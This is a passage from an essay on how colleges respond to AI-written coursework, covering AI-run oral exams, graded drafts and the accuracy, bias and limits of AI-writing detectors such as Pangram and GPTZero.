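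Of the 30 students who answered the first survey, 83% called the AI oral exam more stressful than a written one, as did 63% of the 32 respondents in the spring. About two-thirds or more of each group thought it tested their actual understanding, yet more than half still preferred written exams. Some students with accommodations for anxiety found the AI less intimidating than a professor, while an international student who knew the material struggled to express it in English under pressure. Students who think slowly or stutter can get lower grades than they deserve when the format rewards quick speech. Ipeirotis and Rizakos want colleges to offer adjustable pacing and a text version before using the exam widely.

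After the three models read one another's reasoning, the share of rubric items on which they all gave the same score rose from 29% to 74% in the fall and from 49% to 86% in the spring. They could still agree on a wrong score, though. Ipeirotis and a teaching assistant also graded the fall exams. His grades matched those of Gemini, the most lenient model, but he accepted most of the stricter scores after reading the evidence for them. He and Rizakos acknowledge that this check was informal. A proper one would have experts grade the exams without seeing the models' scores.

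The exam also gives up in-person supervision, which was the reason for going back to 450 B.C. A student at home could repeat answers that a second AI supplies through an earpiece, and Ipeirotis and Rizakos admit that they can't fully prevent this. Follow-up questions make it harder to recite a prepared script, so the exam is still a better check than an unsupervised essay. But with only 36 students, a professor could have held the conversations in about 13 hours. The case for the AI examiner is much stronger with 500 students, where the realistic alternative is no oral exam.

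NYU Stern's *Viva*, the public version of the tool, is free to instructors anywhere during its test phase, and more than 1,000 students have taken an exam on it. By default, students don't see a grade until the instructor releases it, which may reassure someone like Sarah, the WNYC caller who lost faith in her coursework when she realized software was grading it. Viva records every spoken exam so that a professor can listen to any student's answers, though listening to 500 fifteen-minute exams would take 125 hours.

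## Redesigned assignments and AI detectors

A professor who wants to keep the take-home essay can redesign the assignment so that a chatbot is less useful, or check the finished paper for signs of AI. Assigning the essay unchanged is getting hard to defend. In November 2026, England's higher education regulator and Advance HE, an organisation that works on university teaching, published research based on the views of 244 staff and 91 students. Goldbach (2026) reports in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* that they found students can complete many unsupervised assessments "to a high standard using AI tools with limited engagement", sometimes in minutes.

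### Grading the stages

Dan Melzer teaches writing as a process and, according to his UC Davis profile, has written a book about how teachers respond to student work. Krause says that nearly everyone in his field has recommended teaching writing as a process for fifty years, so the approach predates chatbots.

In process-based teaching, students hand in several pieces of work before the final paper, and the teacher grades those too. Suppose a ten-page paper is due in December. In October, a student hands in notes on the reading and a question she wants to answer. In early November, she hands in a rough draft. The professor and a classmate comment on it, and she submits a revision with a short account of what she changed and which advice she ignored. The professor might give 40% of the grade to this earlier work, judging the notes on whether they lead to a real question and the revision on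 whether the argument improved. A messy first draft doesn't lower her grade, so she has less reason to ask a chatbot to tidy it.

But a chatbot can produce rough notes and a clumsy draft as easily as a polished paper, so a teacher who never discusses the drafts with students may just be collecting four AI-written documents instead of one. A teacher can tell that the method is failing when first drafts are already polished, or when revisions change the wording but not the argument. Talking to students about their drafts is a better test. The student in Hsu's essay who couldn't state the thesis of either Claude-written paper would have struggled in a five-minute conversation about the first draft.

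Jeremy Na, a high-school English teacher in San José, said in KQED's *Teachers Strike Back Against AI Cheating* that he assigns no homework and has students do all their reading and writing in class. He sometimes builds an essay sentence by sentence with ninth graders, and he thinks it would be absurd to ask a chatbot for one sentence of opinion about a book. When a paper looks AI-written, he spends about fifteen minutes going through the essay in detail with the student rather than accusing them. He sees AI use in only one or two of his 150 students, but he uses no detector, so he counts only the cases he notices. His classes also get through fewer books.

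A college professor has far fewer classroom hours, and reading one draft from every student as well as the final paper doubles the reading.

Hsu contrasts professors who have gone back to handwriting with those who want students to value process. Leddy asks whether the two have "ever been mutually exclusive", and they clearly haven't. Students can write a first draft by hand in class and revise it at home over the next month. The professor then has a supervised sample of each student's reasoning to compare with the final paper, and students keep the revision time that Wardle says blue books take away. An oral defense of the paper could follow.

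Evidence that any of this works is thin. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, draws on a repository of 1,686 papers about AI in education. Only 52 met the reviewers' standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. Of the 868 papers added in the latest round, 201 were randomized trials or similar designs, but only 32 met that standard. The review is meant for K-12 schools, although most of the new studies took place in colleges and universities.

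These studies test AI tools, so they don't show whether grading drafts reduces cheating. But they suggest that it matters whether students write their own drafts. Walker and colleagues conclude that AI seems more likely to help students who use it to understand new material than those who use it to produce work, though neither use helps consistently. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, students who mainly used ChatGPT to draft essays wrote better ones while they had access to it, but the advantage disappeared when they later wrote an essay without it. The students chose how to use the chatbot, so other differences between them could explain part of this, but the result fits Chiang's forklift comparison.

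### Requirements, grades and a playful threat

Hsu's essay also mentions larger fixes, including dropping core requirements, rethinking grade-point averages and teaching students to be sceptical of AI. Anne Lovering Rounds, who teaches English at a community college, proposes a milder change to requirements. Her college requires every student to take Literature and Composition. In *What Can One English Course Actually Teach?* (Rounds, 2026), she argues for separating the two subjects, because "reading literature doesn't need to come with a writing tax." Beginners have enough to do learning how a poem's metre works, and students who need to write essays could take a separate course, Writing Essays. This would remove the paper from a class where many students see no point in writing one, but it would also remove the accidental learning that Hsu hopes required papers will produce.

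If grade-point averages counted for less, students would lose less by handing in an honest, mediocre paper. But employers and graduate schools would have to go along, and no single professor can make them. Teaching students to be sceptical of chatbots is easier, since chatbots supply plenty of invented sources to practise on. This would help students who trust chatbots too much, but it would do less for Alex, who only needed the chatbots' work to pass.

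Barry Lam, a philosopher in California and a former colleague of Hsu's, tells students at the start that if he senses a certain share of the class is writing with AI, he will grade with it too. Hsu described this to WNYC as "a playful threat". It makes students imagine being in Sarah's position. The threat should worry students who want someone to read their work, but probably not those who feel little attachment to their papers. If Lam carried it out, honest students would also lose a human reader. Walker and colleagues cite one study in which giving teachers an AI support tool lowered students' motivation and confidence, although other studies found that students with AI feedback did as well as those with feedback from a teacher.

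In *What If AI Isn't Cheating?*, Potter quotes Hsu's conclusion that none of the potential fixes "could turn back the preconditions of American youth". Hsu is probably right, given the years of constant testing he described on the radio. But this is a high standard for a fix, since a professor doesn't have to undo the effects of those years to get an honest paper. Na blames the same pressure, which he calls "testmaxxing", for cheating, and he works with younger students, who can change their idea of school more easily.

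Potter thinks colleges share the blame. Most courses, she writes, are now building blocks towards majors and requirements, and students know that they write only to get a grade and complete the block. If a curriculum asks them to achieve specific "learning outcomes", she sees no reason they wouldn't respond with memos. Her criticism also applies to badly run process-based teaching. If a rubric awards five points for notes that cite two sources, the notes become another product that a chatbot can write.

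### How detectors work

Plagiarism software finds the text a student copied, so a teacher can compare it with the student's work. An AI detector estimates from a text's style whether an AI model wrote it, so the teacher has no source to check the work against.

Max Spero, who runs the detection company Pangram, told KQED that its software trains on pairs of similar texts, one by a person and one by AI, and learns to recognise AI habits such as the overuse of "delve". According to Epoch AI, another detector, GPTZero, relies on "perplexity", which measures how surprising the word choices are, and "burstiness", which measures how much that surprise varies across the text. Chatbots tend to choose predictable words throughout, so text that scores low on both measures looks more like AI.

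The software turns its estimate into a score and flags any text above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more AI writing but also wrongly flags more people. A score of 60% commonly refers to the software's confidence, not the share of the paper that AI wrote. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) warns that even treating the score as a probability can mislead.

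The early detectors were poor. OpenAI released its own in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. The same year, researchers tested seven widely used detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers, as Do (2026) recounts in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*. The detectors labelled 61% of the essays as AI-written, Goldbach reports. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one detector flagged nearly 98% of them, while detectors rarely misclassified native speakers' texts. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their prose more predictable.

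### Newer tests

The best commercial detectors have improved a great deal since then. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), the economists Jabarian and Imas tested three of them on 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, including news, reviews, novels and résumés. Epoch AI tested versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 published writers.

Neither test used student work. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) came closer by checking real application essays to an American master's program, using essays from before ChatGPT to count false positives. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) did the same with abstracts of academic papers.

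| Test | Human-written texts | Pangram false positives | GPTZero false positives | Originality.ai false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages from before 2020 | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages from before 2022 | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Isley and colleagues | application essays, 2020–22 | 0.1% or less | 0.1–0.3% | not tested |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% | not tested |

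A small test with no errors doesn't prove that a detector's error rate is zero. A detector that wrongly flags almost 1% of texts could still check 306 of them without a mistake.

Isley and colleagues found no extra false positives among international applicants, so the bias seen in 2023 isn't inevitable, but some tools still have it. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested 13 detectors on 135,389 pairs of academic documents, before and after professional editing. Editing changed the scores even though the author and content stayed the same, and in 7 detectors the change was large enough to matter in practice.

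Detectors have more trouble when a person and a chatbot have both worked on a text. Karr and colleagues had Gemini improve the prose of human-written abstracts. Pangram then flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero 38% to 49%, depending on the period the abstracts came from. The team also put AI rewrites through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI text, and the detectors flagged about 4% or fewer. A student who wrote her own paper and had a chatbot polish it would therefore run a greater risk than one who had a chatbot write everything and then used a humanizer. Whether the polishing is cheating depends on the course, and academics still disagree about where to draw the line, as Palmer (2026) reports in *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?*

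Jabarian and Imas had found a year earlier that Pangram still caught nearly all longer AI passages after a different humanizer had rewritten them. The two results suggest that a detector's success depends heavily on which humanizer a student uses. Students could also try skipping the humanizer and giving a chatbot their old papers to imitate. When Epoch AI gave chatbots five samples of an author's work to imitate, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the results.

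### Ten honest papers

Small error rates add up over a student's time in college. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written papers and its errors are independent. An honest student who writes ten papers has about a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of being flagged at least once. In a lecture of 600 such students, about 57 would be wrongly flagged. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance for each student falls to about 1%.

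The errors may not be independent, because a detector could repeatedly flag a student whose style resembles AI. The application essays from 2020 allow a rough check. GPTZero flagged 1.4% of them, counting weaker verdicts such as "mixed" authorship. Each applicant wrote five essays, so if the errors were independent, 6.8% of applicants would have had at least one essay flagged. The actual figure was 6.4%, which suggests only slight clustering.

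The chance that a flagged paper is AI-written also depends on how many students cheat. Suppose the same detector catches 90% of AI-written papers. If half of 1,000 papers are AI-written, it flags 450 correctly and 5 wrongly. If only 10 are AI-written, it flags 9 correctly and about 10 wrongly, so a flagged student is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* on detectors makes this argument and adds that a university cannot tell which situation it is in. If Hsu is right that Bard students rarely take the shortcut of using AI, a flag there would be weak evidence.

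### What a flag can justify

Even Spero, who sells a detector, calls it a "smoke detector" and thinks it's lazy to give a student a zero because of a flag. A flag can justify a conversation and a closer look at the work. Karr and colleagues recommend examining drafts, revision histories, any AI use the student disclosed, and the student's own explanation. A professor who has graded the stages of a paper already has much of this evidence, so it makes sense to combine detection with process-based teaching.

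Accusations based only on a detector's score often fail. At Washington State University (2026), a third of the AI cases that reached hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in "not responsible" findings because the detector's result was the only evidence. Accusations can still harm students before they fail. In July 2025, Britain's student ombudsman published summaries of six complaints involving alleged AI use. Library Learning Space reports that one came from an autistic student who had received a zero and said the software was biased against their writing style. The software had previously flagged another of the student's essays, and the university later agreed that the student hadn't used AI.

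Many universities have stopped using AI detectors, a trend that AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) describes in the United States. Yale has turned off the AI detector in Turnitin, the plagiarism software that many colleges use, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026). Vanderbilt did so in 2023, after estimating that the tool could have mislabelled around 750 of the 75,000 papers submitted there the year before. The University of Waterloo in Canada followed in September 2025, and South Africa's University of the Free State ended all AI detection in July 2026.

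Others keep the software but limit its use. Idaho State University's *Using the Turnitin AI Writing Detection for Faculty* says that a result alone shouldn't be grounds for acting against a student. Several South African universities treat the software's reports as supporting information, according to ITWeb. Some colleges that check for AI writing also license a chatbot, which makes a flag harder to interpret.

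### The case for detectors

Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026, and some of its professors objected. In the Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026), they pointed out that the university had already banned accusations based only on a detector. They had used Turnitin's detector to decide when to compare a paper with a student's earlier writing, especially in online courses. This seems reasonable, because a professor with hundreds of papers can't investigate all of them.

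Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide the highest false-positive rate it will accept, then choose the detector that misses the least AI writing within that limit. In their tests, only Pangram met a 0.5% limit without missing much more AI text. They recommend a strict limit in education, partly so that students who use AI only to correct their grammar are unlikely to be flagged. Karr and colleagues' results suggest that these students are more likely to be flagged than Jabarian and Imas hope, at least when the chatbot rewrites sentences.

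Spero also argues that the prospect of a check deters students looking for the easiest option. But Joseph Reagle (2026) warned a couple of his students who had handed in sloppy AI-generated work that he would run their later papers through Pangram, and they kept submitting AI-generated work. One seems to have edited the text until it passed the check, but left in a stock chatbot phrase that Reagle recognised. He felt he was almost coaching them to be dishonest.

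The best argument for detectors is that professors will suspect students anyway, and their hunches are less accurate. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had labelled as AI-written. When the officers thought an essay was more likely to be AI-written, GPTZero disagreed about a third of the time. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers accounted for quality. Turning off a university's detector doesn't stop this kind of judgment, and a student whose professor quietly marks down a suspicious paper gets no chance to respond because no one has accused them.
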